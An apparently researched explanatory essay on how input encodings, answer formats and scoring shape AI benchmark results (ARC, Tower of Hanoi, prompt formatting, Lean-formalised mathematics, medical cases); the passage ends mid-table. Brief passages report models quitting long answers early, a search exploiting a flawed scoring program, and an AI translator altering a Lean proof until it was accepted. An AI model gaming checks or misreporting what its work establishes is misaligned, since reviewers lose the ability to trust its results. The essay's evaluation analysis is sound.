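### How a grid becomes a line of text

The AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, up to 30 cells by 30, in which the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. A rule might be "recolour each object according to its size". The solver must apply the rule to a new grid and get every cell right. ARC is now called ARC-AGI-1, and a harder set in the same format, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025.

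People see ARC as pictures, but language models usually receive rows of digits, with one digit for each colour. Here are a horizontal and a vertical bar:

```
0 0 0 0 0        0 0 3 0 0
0 3 3 3 0        0 0 3 0 0
0 0 0 0 0        0 0 3 0 0
```

Read row by row, the left-hand grid is 00000 03330 00000, which keeps the 3s of the horizontal bar together. The right-hand grid is 00300 00300 00300, so zeros separate the 3s of the vertical bar. In a grid 30 cells wide, adjacent 3s in a vertical bar would be about 30 digits apart. The grid can be redrawn from the text, so the two are informationally equivalent in Simon's terms, but finding the bar takes more work in the text.

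Xu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, rotated tasks by 90 degrees to measure the effect on GPT-4. They also replaced the rows with a list of the objects in each grid, which a separate program, ARGA, produced. The table shows how many of the 50 tasks GPT-4 solved.

| Task | Rows of text, horizontal | Rows of text, vertical | Object list, horizontal | Object list, vertical |
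|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill | 46 | 1 | 48 | 49 |
| Move | 12 | 0 | 21 | 20 |
| Pile | 32 | 0 | 42 | 37 |

The rule is the same in both orientations, so a score of 46 or 1 on the fill tasks is weak evidence of whether GPT-4 could work with the rule. With object lists, the difference in scores between orientations almost disappeared.

Xu and colleagues also wrote ARC-like tasks with grids only one row high, where every object is an unbroken run of text. GPT-4 solved 33 of 50 tasks that involved moving a block by one cell, compared with 13 of 50 ordinary ARC tasks. But it solved only 12 when the block had to move three cells. Object lists raised that to 49. The objects were already in one piece, so the lists must have helped in another way, probably by saving GPT-4 from having to work out where each block began and ended.

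In the main result, GPT-4 solved 23 of the 50 ordinary ARC tasks when given object lists, up from 13 without them. The number it solved with correct reasoning rose from 3 to 20. Adding the relations between objects to the lists lowered the total solved to 16.

The choice of those 50 tasks is a problem, however, because ARGA had already solved them. ARGA has several ways of dividing a grid into objects, and for each task the researchers used the one that ARGA judged best for reaching the solution. Listing the objects does some of the model's work, and choosing the division that leads to the answer also gives the model information about the answer. Across all 400 training tasks, the gain was much smaller, from 81 to 97. Xu and colleagues say the score with object lists belongs to ARGA and the language model together.

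### Adapting only the input

An evaluator can also keep the puzzle the same and change how the model reads it. A language model first uses a table, called the embedding layer, to convert each piece of text into a list of numbers, which the rest of the network then processes. In *What is an "Abstract Reasoner"?*, Yun, Sun and Pavlick (2025) retrained only this table in LLaMA2-7b, a small model from 2023.

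Before retraining, the model did no better than guessing on a multiple-choice version of Raven-style puzzles written out in words, or on ACRE, a set of puzzles about which objects switch on a light. Retraining the table brought both scores close to perfect. The ARC score stayed low, which Yun and colleagues attribute to the tasks' complexity and length.

They argue that a poor score without adaptation is weak evidence against abstract reasoning. A program that reasons over one kind of database can't read another kind, but that doesn't mean it can't reason. They acknowledge that the comparison has limits, because a retrained table may solve part of the task as well as translate its input. The retrained table also fails the test for re-encoding, because training adjusted it using the correct answers.

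Their transfer experiment gives evidence for this worry. Most of what the model carried over from simple puzzles to harder ones was familiarity with the words in them. After retraining on Raven-style puzzles with a single shape, the model needed only about 80 examples to do well on more complicated layouts, compared with thousands when it started afresh. The head start was nearly as large when they scrambled the answers in the single-shape puzzles, which left no rule to learn.

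### The same tasks as text and as images

Newer models accept images, so researchers can give them the same task in both forms. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, did this with ConceptARC, a set of 480 ARC-style tasks about simple ideas such as "inside and outside". They tested three models that reason at length before answering:

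| Model | Text | Image | Image, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% | 6.9% |

People scored 73% when working from images. The model o3 beat that score when the evaluator had already converted the pictures into digits, but failed almost completely when it was given the images. Access to Python helped the models with images because they could run image-processing software, but it didn't help with text.

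Beger and colleagues also asked the models for the rule behind each answer and judged whether it was the one the puzzle's designer intended. In one task, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another task, where the answer is the colour in the middle, Claude proposed taking the rarest colours and returning the one with the second-smallest number. That happened to give the right answer, so it would count as a success under ordinary scoring.

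Neither rule would occur to someone looking at the picture, because colours have no numerical order. The text encoding keeps everything in the picture but adds a meaningless order, which the models sometimes used. With images, by contrast, many of the stated rules were the intended ones, but the models failed to produce the grid. They often got its size wrong, and they still had to write their answer as rows of digits. The text score therefore overstated the models' grasp of the ideas, and the image score understated it. A model may not have reached its answer by the rule it stated, but the rule and the answer agreed in over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked.

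Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 new tasks like those in ConceptARC, which has been public since 2023. Each task had ten test grids, and open-weight models received the tasks as text. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the tasks. If a model either found a task's rule or didn't, those two figures would be about the same. If each grid were an independent 63.5% chance, a model would get all ten right only about 1% of the time. The actual result is in between, which suggests that the models often found a rule that worked for some grids but not others.

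### When the model already knows the code

Scores on ARC itself have risen a lot since GPT-4 solved 81 of 400 tasks. Beger and colleagues report that an early version of o3 reached 88% on a set of ARC-AGI-1 tasks in late 2024. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2 at 81 cents a task. A harness from the company Poetiq, which had the same model repeatedly check and improve its answers, raised the score to 54% at $31 a task. Newer models have come out since, so neither figure shows what is possible now.

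Chollet and colleagues also found that Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of the model that reasons for longer, used ARC's colour code without being given it. Their prompt contained grids of digits and didn't mention ARC or colours, yet the model's reasoning included "Target is Green (3)" and "Pattern is Magenta (6)", which are the correct colours for those digits in ARC. They conclude that ARC material was well enough represented in the training data for the model to recognise the puzzles from their format alone.

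This is strong evidence that the model knew the format, but not that it had seen the answers, since the tasks used for official scores are not public. Chollet and colleagues believe that knowing the format helps models with ARC, but they can't say how much it helps or whether any developer deliberately trained on ARC. The organisers' next test, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the format with interactive games.

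This knowledge could still help, because a model that recognises ARC can treat the digits as a picture made of coloured objects and try the kinds of rule that ARC tasks tend to use. Xu and colleagues had to give GPT-4 part of this knowledge through ARGA's object lists, whereas Gemini 3 had learned some of it, including the colour key, in training. A model may therefore have help even when the prompt contains no object lists or colour key. To withhold the colour key from Gemini 3, an evaluator would have to change the puzzles themselves, for example by renumbering the colours or replacing the digits with unfamiliar symbols.

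## Tower of Hanoi and the wording of questions

Most of the ARC experiments changed how a puzzle reached the model. An evaluator also decides how the model must write its answer, and in June 2025 that decision set off a public argument about whether AI models can reason. In a paper from Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. They used four puzzles that they could make larger at will:

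- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of discs from the first of three pegs to the third, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one.
- Checker Jumping: swap a row of red pieces with a row of blue ones by sliding and jumping.
- River Crossing: get pairs of actors and agents across a river in a small boat, without leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there too.
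- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of lettered blocks.

The Tower of Hanoi prompt required a complete list of moves, in which [1, 0, 2] means "move disc 1 from peg 0 to peg 2". A simulator replayed the list, and a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five discs, but the models' accuracy collapsed at around seven or eight. They also wrote less working as the puzzles approached that size, although they had plenty of room for more. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current methods may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* presented the result as support for what sceptics had been arguing for years.

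### The length of the answer

To move n discs, you move the top n − 1 out of the way, move the largest, and then move the n − 1 back on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n discs take 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a critical reply written largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) estimates that each move takes about ten tokens. Apple's tests limited Claude and DeepSeek to 64,000 tokens.

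| Discs | Moves | Tokens for one list |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

The list of moves fits within the limit for up to 12 discs. Even 12 is doubtful, because the prompt also required the complete list whenever the models explored a solution in their working, and two copies would take about 82,000 tokens. But the limit can't explain a collapse at eight discs, where the list takes up 4% of it. In his first version, Lawsen put the maximum at about seven discs, which would have explained the collapse, but he had assumed that models wrote out the whole list again at every step. He corrected this after readers objected, and acknowledges that the collapse came well before the limit. Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 discs from their revised paper.

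### Impossible crossings and a request for a program

Lawsen's objection to the river puzzle is stronger. If the boat holds three people, six or more pairs cannot cross under the rules, but Apple included such cases and counted every one as a failure. The prompt ended "How should they cross the river?", which implies that there is a way. The revised paper uses fewer than six pairs and notes that most models already failed at three pairs, where the solution takes only 11 moves.

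Lawsen also changed the answer format. He asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs. They were highly accurate and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, although he ran only a few trials.

Shojaee and colleagues didn't allow this because programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so a model could produce one from memory. They compare the objection to a student complaining in a calculus exam that software could do the integrals. The possibility of recall is a fair reason not to count the program as a discovery, but if the models can write the procedure down, their failure with eight discs isn't due to not knowing it.

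### Shorter answers, same trouble

The length of the answer alone does not seem to explain the failures. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached, and it still failed consistently from about eight discs. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled from four discs onwards, often making legal moves back and forth without making progress.

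The results on the river puzzle were very different. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable cases and found that Gemini could get 100 pairs across in a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves. The hardest case was five pairs in a boat for three, which has very few solutions. Gemini also had little trouble with three pairs in a boat for two, where the models Apple tested had failed. Much of the original result on this puzzle therefore came from impossible cases and the choice of models.

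Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, went further and let the model move one disc at a time. Software blocked illegal moves and showed the new position after each legal one, so the model no longer had to keep track of the discs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 failed with fewer discs than when they had to write the full list of moves. They got stuck returning to earlier positions and repeating the same moves. Su and colleagues ran each test only once, so the exact number of discs at which each model fails is uncertain.

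These replications show that a long answer was not the only obstacle. But splitting up the task and showing the model the current board may also add a difficulty while removing another. A model that writes the whole list can follow a familiar pattern from the first move, whereas a model given a position from the middle must work out where it is in the pattern.

### Giving up and slipping up

A model's list of moves can be wrong because the model made a mistake or because it stopped early to keep the answer short. Lawsen quotes one model that stopped "to avoid making this too long". *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) separated the two cases by using other models to check the working for such remarks.

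| Model | Correct, 8 discs | Correct, 10 discs | Failures from giving up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 41% | 8% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29% | 5% | 66% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 34% | 7% | 42% |
| o4-mini | 61% | 22% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55% | 16% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22% | 3% | 5% |

For two of the models in Apple's tests, giving up was the main kind of failure in this experiment. The split is approximate because the automatic readers flagged about a fifth of the answers that people had cleared and missed about a fifth of those that people had flagged.

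Models were also sometimes right to give up. Igbinedion and colleagues say that all their puzzles fitted within the models' token limits, but they also estimate that Claude needs 25 tokens per move, because their format spells out each move in words. At that rate, a twelve-disc solution would take about 102,000 tokens, which exceeds Claude's limit of 64,000.

A model that stops giving up may still fail. Igbinedion and colleagues trained a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, on examples of reasoning that contained no such remarks. On seven-disc puzzles, the rate of these remarks fell from 63% to 34%, but correct answers rose only from one puzzle in 30 (3%) to two (7%).

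Mistakes alone could produce a similar collapse. If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of getting the whole list right is p raised to the number of moves. At 99.7% per move, that is 68% for seven discs, 46% for eight and 5% for ten. Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 74%, 41% and 8%, which is quite close, even though most of its failures came from giving up. You therefore can't use the shape of the curve to work out why a model failed.

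A constant error rate doesn't fit all of Apple's evidence, though. With a constant rate, the first mistake would come at roughly the same move however many discs there were, but Claude got past move 100 with ten discs and sometimes failed before move 50 with 12. Shojaee and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-R1 with the randomness in its choice of words turned off, and its accuracy still collapsed at eight discs.

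### Putting the algorithm in the prompt

In one experiment, Apple's researchers added the recursive procedure to the prompt, so the models only had to carry it out. Their accuracy still collapsed at roughly the same number of discs. Shojaee and colleagues found this surprising, because following a method should take less work than finding one, but it fits Lawsen's result. If the models already knew the procedure, the prompt added nothing new, and the difficulty was in carrying out the procedure or continuing to the end.

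They answered that models gained nothing from an algorithm for Checker Jumping either, which is probably less familiar. But that algorithm is only to try every possible move and go back when stuck. It doesn't specify which move to make, so the model still has to do most of the search. The Tower of Hanoi version is therefore much better evidence about whether models can follow instructions.

Each answer format makes different demands:

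| Required answer | What the model has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full list of moves | Know the procedure, carry it out without a mistake and not stop early | Collapse at about seven or eight discs |
| Program | Know the procedure, perhaps from memory | Success with 15 discs |
| A few moves at a time | Pick up the procedure in the middle | Failure from about eight discs |
| One move at a time, board shown | Choose a good next move, without tracking the discs | Failure with fewer discs than the full list |

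More recent tests try to isolate how well a model carries out a procedure it has been given. *LEAD* (2026) gives the model the best strategy and requires the position after every move, which lets evaluators distinguish a badly chosen move from a mistake in updating the board. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) uses ten discs with scrambled labels but requires only the first 30 moves. Its prompt explains how to find which disc moves at any step by writing the move number in binary and finding the last 1. Move 12 is 1100, where the last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disc moves. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses no puzzle. The model gets a dictionary of numbers and instructions on which ones to look up, and only has to keep a running total.

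Results for somewhat newer models are uneven. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from 2025 on nine puzzles, again requiring a full list of moves for the Tower of Hanoi. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the Tower of Hanoi at the fourth level of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro failed at that level but had the best results overall, with about 80% of its answers correct, and was one of only two models that remained reliable on the river puzzle. A model's ability to write out a long Hanoi solution was therefore a poor guide to how well it handled the other puzzles.

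### Formatting that should not matter

Asking for a program instead of a list changes the task, but adding an extra space or a colon after the word "Answer" should make no difference. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested formatting changes that preserved the prompt's meaning, using prompts with a few worked examples followed by a new question. Formatting alone changed LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points.

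The effect persisted with larger models, more examples and instruction tuning. A format that suited one model often didn't suit another, so giving every model the same prompt does not make a comparison fair. An evaluator's choice of format could unintentionally change which model scored higher.

Some of this apparent sensitivity comes from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks, each in 12 wordings. They scored the answers by the usual automatic rules, then had another model judge each answer against the correct one. For multiple-choice questions, the usual rule compares the probabilities the model assigns to each option, rather than using its written answer.

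On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to Chollet's ARC, Gemma-2 scored from 25% to 90% under the usual rule, depending on the wording, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point and the average score was 90%. The usual rule had missed many of Gemma-2's correct answers.

A judge isn't always necessary. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the automatic rules could recognise different ways of writing the same expression, and the ranking of the models was about equally stable whether the rules or a judge marked the answers. Judges are also sensitive to wording. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that small changes to a judge's prompt, such as the order of the marking criteria, shift its scores. This sensitivity matters less when the judge is given the correct answer, and Hua and colleagues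 found that their judge agreed closely with people and with a second model.

Hua and colleagues found that scoring exaggerated the prompt sensitivity of the models they tested, the newest of which dates from April 2025. Their results don't show how much models have improved since LLaMA-2, because they didn't rerun that model or use Sclar and colleagues' prompts.

### Hints and averages

Replacing the letters A to D with the numbers 1 to 4 only re-encodes the question, whereas a hint adds information. In a security test, for example, asking whether a particular line of code is faulty reveals where to look.

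Wording can also mislead, as in Apple's question about how six pairs should cross, which implies that a solution exists. A neutral version would add "if there is no solution, say so" to every puzzle, whether or not it has one. Igbinedion and colleagues included a similar sentence in their Hanoi prompt. Lawsen found that the Blocks World prompt misleadingly asked for the "minimum" sequence of moves, although the simulator accepted any valid sequence. A model that followed the prompt was trying to find the shortest solution, which is much harder than finding any valid one. The prompt in the revised paper leaves out "minimum".

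Averaging over many wordings protects against an unlucky choice of format, and the spread of scores shows how much that choice matters. If the wordings resemble those people use, the average also estimates how well the model will do for them. The average doesn't estimate the best the model can do, since a model that scores 90% with one neutral format and 30% with the others can evidently answer most of the questions.

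A model's average score can also stay stable across wordings while its answers to individual questions change. Hua and colleagues had people check 50 questions from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, in all 12 wordings. Gemma-2 was consistently right or consistently wrong on only 52% of them. On the rest, its success depended on the wording rather than chance, because the model always chose its most probable next word. Gains on some questions cancelled out losses on others in the average, but someone who asks just one of those questions may still get a right or wrong answer depending on the wording.

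Averaging scores across wordings also cannot correct an error that all the wordings share. Twelve paraphrases of Apple's prompt would all have required the full list of moves, and a hint in the original prompt would likewise remain in every faithful paraphrase. If only some of the wordings contain the hint, the average mixes two tests, and the evaluator should report their scores separately.

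## Olympiad and research mathematics

Before Google DeepMind's AlphaProof attempted the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, people translated the problems from English into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. In 2025 newer systems worked from the official wording and did better. In October 2026 OpenAI published hundreds of research results that its model had produced, mostly from a single prompt each. People had stopped translating the problems, but they still supplied other things.

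A formal proof spells out every step, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. In theory a person could check one by hand, but Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that formal proofs have so many steps that computers generally check them.

### One problem in words and in Lean

AlphaProof solved the first problem of the 2024 contest. The task was to find every real number α such that the sum ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n for every positive whole number n. The brackets round down to a whole number, so ⌊2.7⌋ is 2 and ⌊−0.5⌋ is −1. If α is 2, the sum for n = 3 is 2 + 4 + 6 = 12, which is a multiple of 3. If α is 1, the sum for n = 2 is 1 + 2 = 3, which is not a multiple of 2. The answer is the even whole numbers.

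In Lean, the statement might look like this:

```
theorem olympiad_2024_1 :
  {α : ℝ | ∀ n : ℕ, 0 < n → (n : ℤ) ∣ ∑ i ∈ Finset.Icc 1 n, ⌊(i : ℝ) * α⌋}
    = {α : ℝ | ∃ k : ℤ, Even k ∧ α = k}
```

The second line describes the numbers with the property, the third describes the even whole numbers, and the equals sign means that the two sets are the same. ℝ stands for the real numbers, ℤ for the whole numbers and ℕ for the whole numbers from 0 up.

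Lean's ℕ includes 0, so the translator has to add "0 < n" to restrict n to positive numbers. Leaving it out would do no harm here, because when n = 0 the sum is empty and Lean counts 0 as a multiple of 0. In other problems, the same omission makes the formal statement false.

Rounding is riskier because Lean has another rounding function that returns values in ℕ and turns every negative number into 0. With that function, every negative α would have the property, because its sum would always be 0. The statement would still look reasonable and Lean would still accept it as well formed, but the even whole numbers would no longer be the right answer.

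The hardest choice is how to handle the answer. The problem is worded as "determine", but a Lean theorem has to make a definite claim. A translator who writes the answer into the theorem has done a good part of the solving. If the translator leaves it blank, the solver could fill the gap by restating the problem's condition. "The numbers with this property are the numbers with this property" is true and easy to prove, so somebody has to decide what counts as an answer. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaProof had to find the answers as well as prove them.

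If the translation leaves out the answer, it is close to a pure re-encoding, since a person with no idea of the solution could write it. It still saved AlphaProof the work of interpreting English. Unlike the English version, it also allowed automatic marking. Lean either accepts or rejects a proof, so AlphaProof could learn from its own attempts without a person reading them.

*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* reports that AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest in the contest. A separate system handled the geometry problem, and the combined score matched that of a silver medallist. The computation took days, whereas contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

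### Back to the official wording

In July 2025 a version of Google's Gemini model solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that the model read the official problems, wrote its proofs in English and kept to the contestants' time limit. OpenAI announced the same score for an experimental model that also worked in ordinary language.

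Google's researchers still helped Gemini by giving it a collection of good solutions to other problems and putting general tips on Olympiad mathematics in its instructions. They could write those tips before seeing the exam and reuse them the following year, so the tips are quite unlike a hint about a particular problem.

Comparing the 2024 and 2025 results does not isolate the effect of translating the problems into Lean, because the model and the problems both changed. Giving AlphaProof the English text would not have been informative either. It worked in Lean, so it would have failed because it could not read the input, just as GPT-3 would have failed on Raven's drawings. The 2025 results do show that a system no longer needed the translation to do well, although people once again had to mark the proofs.

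Even in its official wording, an Olympiad problem is in a very convenient form for the solver. A committee chose it because it has a solution that a gifted teenager can find in an afternoon. A solver who knows this also knows that it is worth continuing to try and that the solution won't need a theory nobody has invented yet.

### Searching with a scoring program

Research problems come with no such guarantee. One approach is to have a computer generate many candidates and keep the best, which requires somebody to define "best".

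In DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a language model writes programs that construct a mathematical object or search for one, a scoring program measures the results, and the model then modifies the more successful programs. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, say they designed it mainly for problems where the aim is to construct an object with good numerical properties. They tried 67 problems, and preparing each one took them up to a few hours on average. According to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), AlphaEvolve rediscovered most of the best-known constructions and improved several.

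A simple example shows what goes into those hours. How many coins can touch a central coin of the same size without overlapping each other? The answer is six. (AlphaEvolve improved a bound for a version of this problem with spheres in many dimensions.)

An evaluator could encode each coin by two coordinates, but most candidates would then be useless because the coins would overlap the central one or fail to touch it. The evaluator could instead encode each coin by one angle, since the centre of any coin that touches the central one lies on a circle around it. This halves the number of values to search, and every candidate automatically meets one of the two conditions, that each coin touches the central one. The change reveals little about the solution, because anyone who understands the question can see that angles are enough. Telling the system to try evenly spaced angles would reveal the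 solution itself.

The way the program scores overlaps also affects the search. If every arrangement with an overlap gets 0, a near miss scores no better than an arrangement that is far from valid. Scoring by the size of the overlap instead lets the search measure its progress. If the program fails to check for some overlaps, the search may find arrangements that exploit the error. For example, if the program compares each coin only with the next one on the list, a candidate could score 100 with 100 coins by piling the odd-numbered coins on the left and the even-numbered ones on the right. The scoring program is therefore a statement of the problem, and it can be wrong in the same ways as a statement in Lean.

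Some problems also require more than a good score. One of the 67 problems, from the 2025 Olympiad, asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that will cover a grid in a certain way. AlphaEvolve found an optimal arrangement, but a contestant must also prove that no arrangement uses fewer tiles, and scoring individual arrangements cannot prove this.

Any mathematician who uses AlphaEvolve has to write a scoring program, so the results are a fair measure of what the system and a few hours of expert preparation can do together, but not of what the language model can do alone.

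### Four thousand problems

OpenAI's October 2026 release involved much less preparation for each problem. The company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 of the problems. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the manuscripts came from one prompt to one agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its consumer product for hard questions.

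*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. The full solutions amount to about 6% of the original list. An earlier OpenAI announcement had given a success rate of 45%, so such percentages mean little without the list of problems and the time spent on each.

In a large change from AlphaEvolve, nobody had to design an encoding or a scoring program for each of these problems. However, OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the 372. For the rest, outsiders can't check whether the prompt only stated the problem or also suggested a method. They also can't check whether the model was told to prove a statement or to find out whether it was true, which matters because 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples.

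OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated the argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had come with Lean code. By 10 October OpenAI had also repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal for research mathematics.

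About 45% of the papers had some Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog by mathematicians who use Lean. Leech and colleagues count 42% with a complete formal proof. But for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not include a statement of the paper's main theorem. One manuscript proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only a corollary from the paper. This is consistent with OpenAI's description of the files as formalisations of many of the proofs, and OpenAI was still adding to them.

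### A correct proof of a different theorem

Even when the code states the main theorem, it may state it incorrectly. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is 3 or more. If a translator writes ℕ for "positive whole numbers", the statement also includes 0. It is then false, and so can't be proved, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

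A mistake that makes the theorem easier is worse. Suppose that a translator formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem wants to avoid counting the same solution to aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ twice, and adds the condition that c is no larger than a. Then aⁿ is at least as big as cⁿ, and adding bⁿ makes the left side bigger than the right. Lean would accept a correct proof a few lines long, but it wouldn't be a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the file, not that the statement is the one the translator meant.

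Someone therefore has to read the statement, along with every definition it depends on. The amount of reading varies enormously:

| Statement | What a reader has to check |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's October result on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function | Nine lines, using a definition from Lean's expert-checked library |
| The classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines of definitions, written by AI |
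| The Hodge conjecture (the statement only) | More than 10,000 lines |

The first figure comes from Leech and colleagues and the other two from Xena. According to the classification, every finite simple group, a basic building block in the theory of symmetry, is on a certain list. Xena reports never having met anyone who had carefully checked all the definitions, and treats the existence of the proof as the best evidence that they are right. That makes sense for this kind of theorem, because if one definition were wrong, a real group would probably be missing from the list and the theorem would be false.

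The same reasoning fails for a theorem that says something exists. If the translator leaves out a condition, more objects qualify and the proof gets easier. This happened with OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the strong nuclear force, exists. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), a statement by the committee of five experts who reviewed the proof, says that the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. The result stands, but physicists who knew what the theorem was supposed to mean were needed to establish that it was the right one.

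Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that an AI system translating the written proof that people read into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. They found that the Lean proof for OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, doesn't correspond to the written one. The formal theorem still stands, and Hales includes it in his list of formalised results, but the Lean check is no evidence for the written argument.

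Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't rule out faithful translation of ordinary papers, which human experts manage with effort.

### What people still supplied

Even apart from the prompts, which nobody outside OpenAI has seen, the model started with a good deal of help because mathematicians had written the conjectures. A conjecture picks out, from endless possible statements, one that experts consider interesting and plausible. The two columns given to BACON narrowed its problem in a similar way, but they left only a few steps to the law, whereas experts had failed to prove some of these conjectures for decades.

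Humans also wrote most of the definitions and selected most of the problems. A good definition can put a result within reach, as LISP put the concept of number within AM's reach. The problems came from about 4,000 questions that someone had thought worth recording, which are not a random sample of mathematics and probably favour topics with a large literature for the model to draw on.

The model took more from that literature for some results than for others. The zeta function paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers is whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had known since 1970 that no such algorithm exists for whole numbers, and the obvious plan was to extend that result by finding a suitable description of the whole numbers in terms of fractions.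 Nobody had found one, and the model's proof does not use one. It relies on two other new results from the same release, so some of the work it built on was the model's own.

Readers can only make this kind of judgement if a paper says where its ideas came from. In the Yang–Mills case, Douglas and colleagues found that the submission did not properly credit the earlier work its construction relies on. The omission doesn't make the proof less correct, but it would lead readers to attribute too much of the proof to the model.

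A mathematician who wants a particular conjecture settled can give a model most of this help, because the conjecture, the definitions and the literature already exist. The October results are much weaker evidence about whether a model could also find the questions. To test that, an evaluator could train a model only on mathematics published before some date, give it no list of problems, and see whether it proposed conjectures that mathematicians later found worth working on.

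## Medical cases written up by doctors

In most medical tests of language models, a doctor has already turned the patient's complaints into a tidy case. Somebody who feels ill usually has only a few complaints and perhaps a wrong guess about the cause, unlike a mathematician who gives a model a famous conjecture that is already written down.

An exam question might read: "A 30-year-old man with insulin-treated diabetes has had 12 hours of vomiting, thirst, abdominal pain and deep, rapid breathing after omitting his insulin." The answer is diabetic ketoacidosis, an emergency in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, wrote a script for a patient who may have the same illness and describes it in four messages:

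| What the patient types | In the exam question | What the writer did |
|---|---|---|
| "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning" | Vomiting | Left out the misleading guess |
| "since last night cant keep much down thirsty tired" | 12 hours, thirst | Worked out the duration and dropped the tiredness |
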